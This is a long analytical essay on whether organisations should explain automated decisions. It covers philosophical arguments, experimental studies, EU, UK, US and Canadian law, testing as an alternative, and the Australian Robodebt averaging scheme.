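Lazar argues that governing power must be used through proper procedures and by someone with the authority to use it. It must also be public, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen could work out whether both conditions hold. That requires explanations of what rules the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it, but not a technical account of the model's inner workings. He argues that people would have reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator, and that good results likewise can't replace these explanations.

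His opponents reply that most people would choose a medical treatment that works over one that doctors can explain, much as the ICO's jurors did for strokes. Lazar agrees about medicine but thinks it is a special case. Researchers can test a treatment in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. A court that detains a defendant because software predicts he will be rearrested has none of these advantages, and it can never find out whether he would have been rearrested if released.

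If nobody can check a system's decisions to refuse or detain people, years of use won't produce the record needed to justify explaining those decisions less.

But Lazar doesn't ask for an explanation with every decision either. He says that those in power must be able to explain their decisions when called on, and that explaining the system as a whole is often enough, so an organisation could fulfil this duty without writing to any refused applicant. Where publishing the details would help people game the system, the organisation can explain it privately to elected representatives.

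### Whether explained decisions seem more just

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) tested how explanations affect people's sense that a decision was just. Its fictional cases covered loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, and all ended badly for the person concerned. In one, a driver called Sarah misses the cheapest insurance rate. She is 35, has driven for 17 years, and has had one accident, which wasn't her fault.

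The researchers wrote four styles of explanation:

| Style | What Sarah might learn |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Which factors counted for or against her, and how strongly |
| Sensitivity | She would have qualified if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night |
| Case-based | A similar customer, Claire, had an accident the following year |
| Demographic | 29% of female drivers qualified, as did 31% of drivers in their thirties |

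Participants rated how much they agreed with the decision, how well they understood it, and how far they thought its factors were appropriate, its process was fair and its outcome was deserved.

In the first study, 19 people went through 15 cases in a laboratory and said what they were thinking. Some objected to judging anyone by statistics about other people, and one complained that there was no room for negotiation. Participants accepted refusals more readily when the explanation named something the person could realistically have done differently, and were less forgiving of factors outside anyone's control, such as gender or place of birth. None of these objections seems likely to fade as a system gets older, which supports the view that newness isn't what matters.

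The second study randomly assigned 325 people online to five groups of 65. Four groups each saw one style of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw none. The style made little difference. Ratings of whether the process was fair differed only for loans, where the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Ratings of whether the factors seemed appropriate also differed.

In the third study, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person's loan or insurance refusals. This time the style mattered, with participants consistently rating case-based explanations as less fair than sensitivity explanations and the factors as less appropriate. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style get used to it and pay more attention to the facts of the case.

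Most refused applicants get one letter from one lender, so their position is closer to that of participants in the second study than in the third. Changing the letter's style of explanation would probably do little for their sense of justice. The published tests compare the four styles with one another, so they don't show whether getting an explanation was better than getting none. The sample was also not representative, and the participants had nothing at stake.

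People who said they understood a decision also tended to call the process fair (a correlation of 0.40), but this doesn't show that understanding made it seem fair. The correlation between seeing the process as fair and seeing the outcome as deserved was stronger, at 0.69. The comparable figure was 0.48 in a 2001 review of 45 studies of justice in organisations and other institutions.

A good explanation can still get a low rating. If Sarah learns that her insurer is charging her more partly because Claire had an accident, she has some reason to be annoyed. On Vredenburgh's account, she should be told so that she can do something about it. The participants couldn't appeal, switch insurers or ask for a human review, so the study couldn't test whether the explanations helped people act.

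### Whether information about the system is enough

Suppose the benefits office publishes the purpose of its software, the data it uses, its error rate for each group and how well the appeals process works, but not the reasons for individual refusals. Buijsman describes two frameworks for this kind of disclosure, one by Loi and colleagues (2021) and one of his own (2024). They would let people object to a system that pursues the wrong goal or treats some group badly, and help them plan how to deal with the system. Neither framework requires an explanation of the model's inner workings.

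But they don't help someone whose own case went wrong. Suppose an applicant earns £1,450 a month, and the office records this as her weekly wage. The software treats her as earning about £6,283 a month and refuses her. She reads that 0.5% of refusals are wrongful and that anyone may appeal. Both statements are true, but she can't tell from them whether her own refusal was wrongful. A letter saying "We refused you because you earn £6,283 a month" would show her the mistake immediately.

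In this case the office could also solve the problem by showing her the data it held. That wouldn't work if the data were right but the reasoning was wrong. Suppose the office correctly recorded a one-off compensation payment, but the software treated it as regular income. The applicant would check her file, find no errors and perhaps give up. As Buijsman points out, people may accept the facts behind a decision and still dispute what follows from them. To do so, they need to know how the decision-maker reasoned.

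Vredenburgh's own position is less demanding. She would require organisations to explain their rules in general terms, give the reasons for those rules and provide free experts who can help people use them. She doesn't think they usually have to reveal what motivated each decision. One of her examples is the Australian scheme that spread people's annual income evenly over the year and wrongly accused benefit claimants of owing money. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with irregular earnings could correct the mistakes in their own cases without a detailed individual explanation.

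That worked because the method, like the Finnish points table, was simple enough for people to apply to themselves. Vredenburgh's free experts are meant to help when the rules are more complicated. She describes how Indiana automated its welfare applications and claimants began to receive notices of "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have phoned a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. But a caseworker who can look up the file is giving a case explanation, even if the law requires only that she be available by phone.

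Experts can also find discrimination that shows up only across many cases. If many people like Behm went to the same adviser, the adviser could notice that employers kept rejecting applicants with the same diagnosis. Vredenburgh therefore accepts the approach of American discrimination law, in which a suspicious statistical pattern can oblige an employer to justify how it hires. She thinks loans call for stricter rules, since a refusal of credit usually matters more than a rejection by one employer. The comparison looks weaker if most employers in a town buy the same test, because an applicant who fails it loses the chance of a job with all of those employers.

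Karlan and Kugelberg's *No right to an explanation* (2025) accepts that explanations are sometimes important but argues that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. The examples above partly support this. A published rule is enough for the student choosing a course, and an adviser with a hundred files is better placed than any applicant to find discrimination. But the woman with the misrecorded wage needs the reason for her own refusal, and she can't know in advance that she will need it.

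One compromise is to explain decisions only on request. If 5% of the benefits office's refused applicants asked for reasons, it would write 500 letters instead of 10,000 and spend £3,000 a year instead of £60,000. But applicants who need an explanation may not request one, because they assume the computer must be right or don't know they can ask. A sensible compromise would tell everyone the main reason in a sentence, which costs little once the software can produce it, and give the full account to those who want it.

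Buijsman offers another solution for software whose output can't be explained. He argues that the decision has to be explainable, not the software. An organisation may use an opaque system to support a human who makes the decision and can give her own reasons for it. It should avoid systems whose output is effectively the decision, because the human then has to check an answer she can't account for. This is attractive in principle, but the organisation loses much of the saving that led it to buy the software. It also works only if her stated reasons are the real ones, rather than justifications made up after following the software.

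### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about certain automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", which is a process explanation. Organisations must do this when they collect the data from the person, or normally within a month if they get the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later.

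Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Where it permits them, the organisation must usually let the person give their view, contest the result and have a human step in. The article doesn't mention explaining individual decisions, and *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation.

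The Court of Justice settled much of that disagreement in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the check had worked, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given enough information. When the Vienna authorities declined to enforce that decision, the case went back to an Austrian court, which referred it to the Court of Justice.

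The Court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach a particular result. This is much closer to a case explanation than to a general description of credit scoring. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

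The Court had already widened the scope of the rules in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Without that ruling, a scoring company could have said that the lender made the decision, and the lender could have said that it didn't know how the score worked.

The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems even when a human makes the final decision. These include systems for judging creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. She can't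 use Article 86 if other EU law already gives her that right.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation kept its original date. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. An organisation could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply. An applicant refused by software alone can avoid this argument by using the GDPR instead.

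In the UK, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the national version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations may now let software make significant decisions in more circumstances, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about the decisions, let them comment, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the outcome. The Act doesn't specify how much of that information must consist of reasons. These requirements apply only when there is no meaningful human involvement, so their reach will depend on what counts as meaningful.

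### North American rules

The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant about a refusal. The notice must give the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant didn't reach the required score isn't specific enough. The rule applies equally whether a person or software makes the decision.

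In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule, said in a circular that lenders must follow it even if their models are too complex to explain. Such circulars interpret the law but don't bind lenders. Nobody should rely on them much, since the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons is in the statute and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on any circular.

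California's rules are closer to what Vaassen wants. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about areas such as jobs, housing, education, lending and healthcare. Before using it on someone, a business must explain its purpose, how it works and, if the rules allow opting out, how to do so. Afterwards, the person can ask about the logic and the outcome in their case. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet these requirements.

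Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. Before launching a system, a department must assess its likely impact on people, rate that impact at one of four levels and publish the result. The department must also review the assessment on a schedule and update it whenever the system's functions or scope change.

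The level affects how much explanation people get. Under the original 2019 directive, the lowest level required only a web page about common results. At the second level, people could ask for an explanation when the department denied them something, and at the top two levels they received one with every denial. The Canadian government has since revised the directive, most recently in 2025, but the requirements still depend on a system's impact.

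| Law | Trigger | Moment | Content | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Software alone makes a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | When the organisation collects the data, or usually within a month of getting it elsewhere | The logic, importance and likely consequences | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same, plus a request | At any time, including after the decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | In force; the Court clarified it in 2025 |
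| GDPR, Article 22 | The same kind of decision | On challenge | Human intervention and a chance to contest the result | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A harmful and significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | On request, after the decision | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Original date of August 2026; usefulness before December 2027 open to dispute |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | After the decision and on challenge | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it | In force since February 2026 |
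| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit or similar adverse action | Generally within 30 days of a completed application | The specific main reasons, or notice of the right to request them | In force |
| California's automated decision rules | Technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in a significant decision | Before use, and on request afterwards | Purpose, workings and opt-out, then the logic and outcome | Existing users must comply by January 2027 |
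| Canada's directive | A federal department uses software for an administrative decision | Before launch, around each decision and after a change | A published impact assessment, a notice and an explanation | In force since 2019; revised in 2025 |

Whether these laws apply depends almost entirely on how the decision affects the person. None lets an organisation stop explaining decisions because its system has a good record. Of the duties in the table, only one, in Canada's law, arises because the system has changed. It requires the organisation to update an assessment of the whole system, but not to tell previously refused applicants that they might now succeed.

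The GDPR requires organisations to assess risky new processing before they begin, and to review the assessment when the risk changes, but they don't have to publish it or send it to the people affected. The GDPR and California's rules also require organisations to notify each new applicant before a decision, even when the software is ten years old.

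## The case for testing and auditing instead of explaining

A lender that owes an applicant reasons for its decision can't send her its software's test results instead, however good they are. Some writers think the results should count for more than the reasons. They argue that if software makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, fewer people get hurt, and that this matters more than whether anyone can explain how the software works.

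### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The argument is strongest in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), whose argument Buijsman summarises, asks why software should meet a standard that medicine itself often fails. London argues that where nobody understands the underlying causes, choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain harms patients, since some go undiagnosed and others have tests they didn't need.

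A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false.

This argument depends on not knowing what causes an outcome, so it doesn't apply to every automated decision. Nobody fully knows why some borrowers default, and a lender might fairly say that its model finds patterns no loan officer could put into words. But people wrote the conditions for a hardship grant, so nobody has to discover why an applicant qualifies. Software that didn't apply those conditions would have no proper basis for its decisions, even if they were usually right.

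### Believing a result without seeing how it came about

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a general account, which they call computational reliabilism, of when to believe an opaque system. On this account, a physician may believe that a chemotherapy dose is right if the system that recommended it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. She doesn't need to know how the system arrived at the dose.

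In Durán's later definition, which Buijsman quotes, the signs of a reliable algorithm include formal methods, performance measures, the competence of the experts involved and the research culture they work in. A high test score is therefore not enough. Buijsman gives the example of a system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. It might do well on a test set, but it would not count as reliable because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, add that their list of signs is open-ended and that different signs justify different degrees of trust.

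They also argue that explanations can't provide the reassurance people want from them. Suppose a hospital has an opaque program that classifies skin cancers, and it buys a second program that draws a heatmap or decision tree to show how the first one reached its answer. The picture may be appealing, but the doctor has no reason yet to believe it, because the second program may have ignored something that mattered to the first and may be just as opaque. If she asked for an explanation of the explanation, she would have the same problem again.

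An examiner can escape this regress by testing the explanation. If the second program reports that the colour of a mole decided the diagnosis, she can change the colour in the image and see whether the first program's diagnosis changes. But then she trusts the explanation because it passed a test, which is close to what Durán and Jongsma recommend for the classifier itself. The regress doesn't arise for a scorecard that anyone can add up by hand.

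They don't think a reliable result settles what to do. A physician can have good grounds for believing a diagnosis and still have to work out which treatment is desirable. In their response to critics, they say she needn't be a programmer but should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the data behind it are any good. She would need more than an accuracy figure to do that.

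### Other remedies for the same needs

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) asks what people want explanations for and looks for another way to meet those needs. Buijsman discusses three needs that Krishnan considers.

One reason to want explanations is that staff need to justify acting on an output. Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, answers that a reliable process provides that justification.

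People also want explanations to detect discrimination. Krishnan replies that an auditor can find it by comparing outcomes across groups, and that engineers can correct many biases without making the model explainable. Svea Ekonomi's scoring partly supports her. A comparison of men and women with similar finances would have shown that sex affected the scores, without anyone having to wait for the outcome of one refused man's complaint. But someone has to choose which groups to compare, and an auditor who compared only men and women would have missed the points the system gave for speaking Swedish.

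Overseers still need a way to combine their own judgement with the software's. Krishnan suggests that for this they only have to know which features the software used. A doctor who knows that it did not use the X-ray can give her own reading of the X-ray more weight. This is sensible, but a list of inputs is part of a process explanation, so Krishnan is proposing a small explanation rather than a substitute for one. Buijsman doubts that the list is enough, because in experiments people have gained little from seeing how much each input counted.

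### What statistics and proofs can establish

Statistical evidence is one of two alternatives to explanation that Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe. It measures how well a system performs overall. A hospital might find that fewer patients die when its doctors use a diagnostic tool, or an auditor might find that a lender approves more men than women after controlling for other factors.

They accept that if the version of a system without explanations makes fewer errors, society might choose just to monitor it, checking that the errors don't target protected groups and that they even out for each individual. The check on individuals matters because an error rate of 5% could mean that everybody gets a wrong decision one time in twenty, or that one person in twenty gets a wrong decision every time. Overall accuracy is 95% either way, but an applicant who gets a wrong decision can expect a better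 result from trying again only in the first case.

Statistical evidence suits problems where people can define the outcomes completely and are willing to hold someone strictly liable for bad ones. Under American product liability law, someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone examining how the manufacturer chose the design. This puts the burden of inspecting and testing on the manufacturer, which has the money and expertise to do both.

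The benefits office could adopt a similar rule and compensate everyone it wrongly refused, whatever the cause. It would then have a strong reason to test its software, and applicants would not have to prove fault. But they would still have to show that the refusal was wrongful. A wrongful refusal can be harder to recognize than a broken leg, because the applicant may not know that she was eligible.

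The other alternative is a formal guarantee, a mathematical proof that a system always behaves in a specified way. People trust encryption partly because of such proofs. It may be possible to design a vote-counting system that provably follows an agreed procedure, and a lottery can be provably fair even though nobody can fully explain how its pseudo-random numbers were generated. Doshi-Velez and colleagues regard guarantees as the gold standard when they are available. Guarantees are seldom available because most real problems are too messy to specify completely.

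Neither alternative shows who or what was to blame for a particular refusal. The woman with the misrecorded wage learns nothing about her own case from an overall error rate. A proof that the software always applies the income limit correctly would rule out a miscalculation, but not the mistake in her record or an unlawful limit.

### Testing a system with no track record

An organisation can build up a record of how new software performs before letting it decide anything, or at least everything. Supporters of testing can give this reply if supporters of early explanation object that trust based on past performance seems to be no help with a system that has no past.

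The benefits office could start by testing the software on applications from past years. Caseworkers would establish the right answer for each, and the office would compare the software's answers with theirs. If the software made no mistakes in 240 randomly chosen refusals, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 1.25%, the same as after 240 error-free cases in live use, but without putting any applicant at risk.

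A trial of this kind also helps with small groups. If 200 people without a fixed address are refused each year, collecting 240 of their cases after launch takes about 14 months. If the office has kept its files long enough, it can pull out 240 such cases in an afternoon, though it still has to know that this group is worth checking.

However, new cases may not resemble old ones. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote gives two main reasons to worry about opaque medical models. One is generalisability, which is whether a model still works on cases unlike those it learned from. A system that performed well on last year's claimants may do badly after a factory closes and different kinds of people start to apply.

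A parallel run deals with this by using current cases. The software produces an answer for every new application, but only the caseworkers' decisions take effect. Suppose the two disagree on 120 of 2,000 applications. A panel examines these files without knowing which answer came from the software, and finds that the software was right in 80 cases and the caseworkers in 40. The software therefore made 40 fewer mistakes, a difference of two percentage points. Mistakes that both made don't affect this difference, because they add equally to each total. If the software and the caseworkers were equally good, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a thousand parallel runs.

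The panel also has to check some of the cases where the two agreed, since both may have been wrong. If it checks 240 of these at random and finds no mistakes, the office can conclude with 95% confidence that the software got no more than about 3.2% of the 2,000 applications wrong. This is a reasonable first estimate, and it doesn't require an explanation of how the software works.

The office could then release the software in stages. If one refusal in twenty is wrongful, stopping after the first 200 refusals means about ten people are wrongly refused, compared with 500 in a full year. If the office chooses the first applicants at random, it can compare their outcomes with those of people whose applications still go to caseworkers. A staged release also shows how people behave once the software's decisions take effect. Staff may stop reading the files, for example, or applicants may learn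 which answers get them a grant. But the ten people are still owed their money, and the office will find all of them only if it checks all 200 refusals.

Staged release is harder for a lender, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can lend to a small random sample of them and see who repays, at the cost of some bad debts. A court could hardly release defendants at random for the same purpose.

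Unlike an explanation, a test that checks only whether answers are correct can't reveal that the software made a correct refusal for the wrong reason, such as the applicant's address. An auditor can still check for this by changing the address on a few hundred applications and counting how many answers change.

At that point, testing and explaining are nearly the same activity. An investigator explains a single refusal using the auditor's method, but reports one result to the applicant instead of a total to the organisation. An organisation that can run the audit could therefore send applicants explanations of their own cases for little extra cost.

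### What informed members of the public chose

The ICO's two citizens' juries are some of the best evidence on whether people would accept test results in place of reasons. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report how 18 jurors in Manchester and 18 in Coventry voted at the end of each discussion. The jurors considered three systems. The least accurate performed worse than a human expert, but people could follow its reasoning from start to finish. The middle one matched an expert and showed which variables mattered but not how. The most accurate one outperformed experts but gave no explanation.

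| Scenario | Most accurate, no explanation | Expert-level, partial explanation | Least accurate, full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 9 | 20 | 7 |
| Offering offenders rehabilitation | 8 | 13 | 15 |

In the medical scenarios, nearly everyone chose accuracy. Jurors pointed out that doctors don't normally explain how they diagnosed a stroke, and one compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. In the other two scenarios, about three-quarters of the jurors gave up some accuracy for at least a partial explanation. They thought rejected applicants could learn from the reasons, and that there isn't necessarily one best person for a job. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems,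 while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one.

The contrast between medicine and the other scenarios may partly reflect the evidence the jurors heard. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, who could describe the harm a wrong answer can do. In the other scenarios, the witnesses were recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the software but not be subject to it. Testimony from a rejected job applicant might have changed some votes, though it is hard to say in which direction.

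Jurors may also have based their answers on what they already expect from people. According to HERC's project web page, *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a majority felt that automated decisions generally need no explanation where human decisions wouldn't usually get one. That standard makes the right to an explanation depend on custom, and the custom could be a bad one.

Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, adapted the juries' materials for shorter discussions. They held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US, covering stroke diagnosis, job screening, credit scoring and law enforcement. Participants gave several reasons why an explanation might be unnecessary, including that they might not understand it or that the reason for the decision might be obvious, as when a camera photographs a driver going through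 a red light.

Some participants also held that verified accuracy makes explanation unnecessary. A German participant said that if he knew a system worked well in 19 out of 20 cases, he wouldn't necessarily need to know how. Other participants in Germany heard the same figure and thought about the twentieth case. One worried that if every employer used the same software, sending a thousand applications would be no better than sending a hundred. The software's errors could then fall repeatedly on the same person, who would not be reassured by a 95% accuracy rate.

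An American participant chose the most accurate credit-scoring system because she doubted that she would understand an explanation, but only if she could appeal the score and discuss it with someone. Another American participant thought an appeal was no use on its own: "You need the explanation to make the appeal." The researchers changed the voting procedure as they went along, so they don't report the votes. With sixty people in five workshops, the study can show which arguments people find persuasive but not how many people each one persuades.

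Both studies made participants choose between accuracy and explanation, but real organisations don't always face that choice. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. The votes therefore indicate what people would give up if they had to choose, and an organisation should show that it faces this choice before relying on them.

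### From an accurate model to an accurate decision

London, Durán, Jongsma and Krishnan all judge a system largely by its results. Buijsman accepts this standard for the sake of argument but replies that they measure the wrong results. In important decisions, a human usually decides what to do with the software's output, so the final decision may be more or less accurate than the software.

Suppose the software is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and an overseer overrules it in 100. She corrects 20 of its 50 mistakes but also overturns 80 correct answers. The office then makes 110 wrong decisions, so it is 89% accurate, while the software alone is 95% accurate. Now suppose that a more explainable system is right in only 920 cases, but its explanations help her see when to step in. She corrects 40 of its 80 mistakes and overturns ten correct answers, which leaves 50 wrong decisions. The office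 is now 95% accurate, even though it uses less accurate software.

These figures are invented and based on the assumption that reasons help overseers a great deal. Buijsman cites experiments in which people ignored good advice or followed bad advice, but he admits that the usual kinds of explanation have done little to help.

Buijsman also thinks explanations matter after a decision has been made. People who appeal need to know the reasoning they are disputing, and engineers who repair a system need to know why it failed. Engineers can sometimes guess the cause from the mistake itself, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Subtler mistakes are harder to trace, and Buijsman thinks explanations would allow more targeted repairs. He concedes that this may be partly wishful thinking, because engineers can often do little except retrain the model on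 different data, even when they know what went wrong.

Supporters of testing have a good answer to the point about overseers, which is to test the whole process. The benefits office could run its trial with caseworkers free to overrule the software, and measure how many final decisions were wrong. Durán and Jongsma say that medical AI should be understood together with the people who use it, so they have no reason to object. Buijsman agrees that if the whole process does better with an opaque system, its results give no reason to reject that system, although people may still object that it violates their rights. The main thing such a trial would miss is the value of repairs, which builds up over years.

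### Explaining the decision and not the model

Buijsman proposes that the decision must be explainable, but the software need not be. In his medical example, software suggests possible diagnoses and further tests for a patient who may have sepsis, but it doesn't determine whether she has it. The doctors decide that from the test results, so they can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the software.

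His example of a health insurer, taken from Zerilli and colleagues (2019), is closer to the decisions that banks and benefits offices make. Software scores each claim, and the insurer automatically pays those that score high enough, regularly checking some of them to make sure the software is still accurate. Employees assess the rest without the software's help and pay a sizeable share of them. Every rejected claimant can therefore get reasons from the person who rejected the claim. The insurer also keeps much of the saving from automation, because its staff handle only the claims that weren't paid automatically.

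The arrangement works only if automatic approvals do little harm to other people. An insurer can pay one more valid claim without refusing another, but an employer with five interview slots can't shortlist one applicant without taking a place from someone else. The employer would need to explain its automatic approvals too.

Even at the insurer, some of the unfairness could come from the sorting. Suppose two towns send in equally good claims, but the software automatically pays 80% of the valid claims from the first and only 40% from the second, leaving the rest to staff. If staff wrongly reject 5% of the valid claims they see, the first town loses 1% of its valid claims and the second loses 3%. Staff give each rejected claimant their honest reasons, but those reasons don't include the software's sorting, which made rejection three times as likely in the second town. The insurer would find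 the difference only by comparing the towns' outcomes.

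## Whether explanation prevents wrongful decisions

Several governments have introduced or changed software that then made thousands of wrongful decisions. Inquiries, courts and auditors later worked out what went wrong, and their findings allow a rough check on whether an explanation at launch would have prevented the harm.

An explanation could prevent a wrongful decision in three ways. The person affected might read it and notice that the organisation has a fact about them wrong. Staff or lawyers might read it and notice that the rule itself is wrong. Or the system's designers might find the fault while trying to write the explanation.

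The cases are a biased sample. An agency that found a fault while drafting its launch notice probably fixed the fault quietly, without an inquiry, and nobody investigates an unexplained system that works well. The cases can therefore show how explanation succeeds or fails, but not how often.

### How averaging created debts in Australia

Vredenburgh's Australian example, the scheme that spread people's annual income evenly over the year, is usually known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services ran it from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records normally gave only an annual total from each employer.

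Before Centrelink's automated debt scheme, a compliance officer who found a mismatch between the income a person had reported and the tax office's annual figure asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could average the annual figure only as a last resort. Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that under the scheme the department stopped asking employers and left people to find the evidence themselves. If they didn't reply or left gaps, the department filled the gaps with averages, at first by hand and from July 2016 by software. The department had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and it planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17.

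Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging it over the year wrongly assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing.

Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. Someone with an income of A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$50. The software calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850, although she owes nothing. If she hasn't replied to the letters, it adds a 10% recovery fee, which brings the bill to A$6,435.

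The software averaged income over the period of employment the employer reported, so this illustration assumes that her employer reported the whole year. Employers did make such mistakes. Glenn describes a Ms H, who left a job in November 2010 but whose tax record showed her working there for the entire financial year. A student who worked two weeks in each holiday might also appear to have worked continuously. Averaging could also favour people, but the department told Glenn it had never modelled how many debts would be too high and how many too low.

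The woman in the illustration would have seen what was wrong if the department had told her, "If you don't enter your earnings for each fortnight, we will assume that you earned the same amount in every one." Instead, the department asked people to "confirm" their income information. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed his because the annual total was correct, and received a bill for A$3,777.43. Glenn found that neither the letters nor the online system clearly explained this averaging, and recommended that both do so.

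Six of his case studies show how far the demands fell once somebody looked at better evidence, and what had stood in the way.

| Person | First demand (A$) | After reassessment (A$) | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | 5,874.53 | 0 | The business had changed hands, and staff wanted payslips |
| Ms C | 4,386.09 | 507.55 | One employer had closed and another had archived its records |
| Mr S | 3,777.43 | 0 | He didn't know that confirming a correct total would trigger averaging |
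| Ms G | 2,914.20 | 610.07 | Letters went to an online account she had set up only for Medicare |
| Ms D | 2,203.24 | 332.21 | She had payslips but couldn't see how to enter them |
| Ms B | 1,441.64 | 267.51 | Letters went to her parents' address while she was overseas |

The demands fell from a total of A$20,597 to A$1,717. These people had complained, and Glenn chose their cases to illustrate problems, so the table is not evidence of the average debt.

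### People who understood the fault and still got a bill

The missing sentence would probably have saved Mr S a good deal of trouble, but it would not have helped Ms B, who says she never received the letters. In a pilot the department ran in 2015, only 40% of people got in touch after the first letter. By default, the department would average the income of the other 60%, so the people most exposed to the fault were also the least likely to read about it.

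Some complainants had already worked out the fault themselves. Ms D suspected that the department had averaged her income, and she had payslips, a tax return and a diary of her hours. She asked for a reassessment online on 3 November 2016. She got a text message at two the next morning saying the original decision stood. The debt came down only after she handed in her payslips at an office and asked again, and a specialist recalculated it.

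Ms H had no payslips. She sent bank statements and an employment contract, and said an officer told her there was nothing she could do without payslips and a certificate from her old employer. The department's own files showed that it had confirmed her leaving date with the employer in December 2010.

The tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for two years, but the department asked about income from up to six years earlier. Vredenburgh's view that people could correct their own cases once campaigners had publicised the method is therefore too hopeful. It holds only for people who still had the evidence and could get someone to look at it.

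A person can also get a debt wiped without learning how it arose. According to The New Daily (2023), a Ms Masterton took successful Federal Court action in 2019 to have hers wiped. She later told the Royal Commission into the scheme that she still didn't know how or why the department had raised it.

Individual challenges did little to change the rule. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme was running. The department could lose each case, cancel the debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. Other claimants had little chance of hearing about the rulings. The Royal Commission later recommended a system for publishing significant first-instance tribunal decisions.

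The scheme ended when the argument moved from individual debts to the rule used to calculate them. In September 2019, the Commonwealth Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government then agreed to a court order in *Amato v The Commonwealth* that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, according to a Senate committee report reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022).

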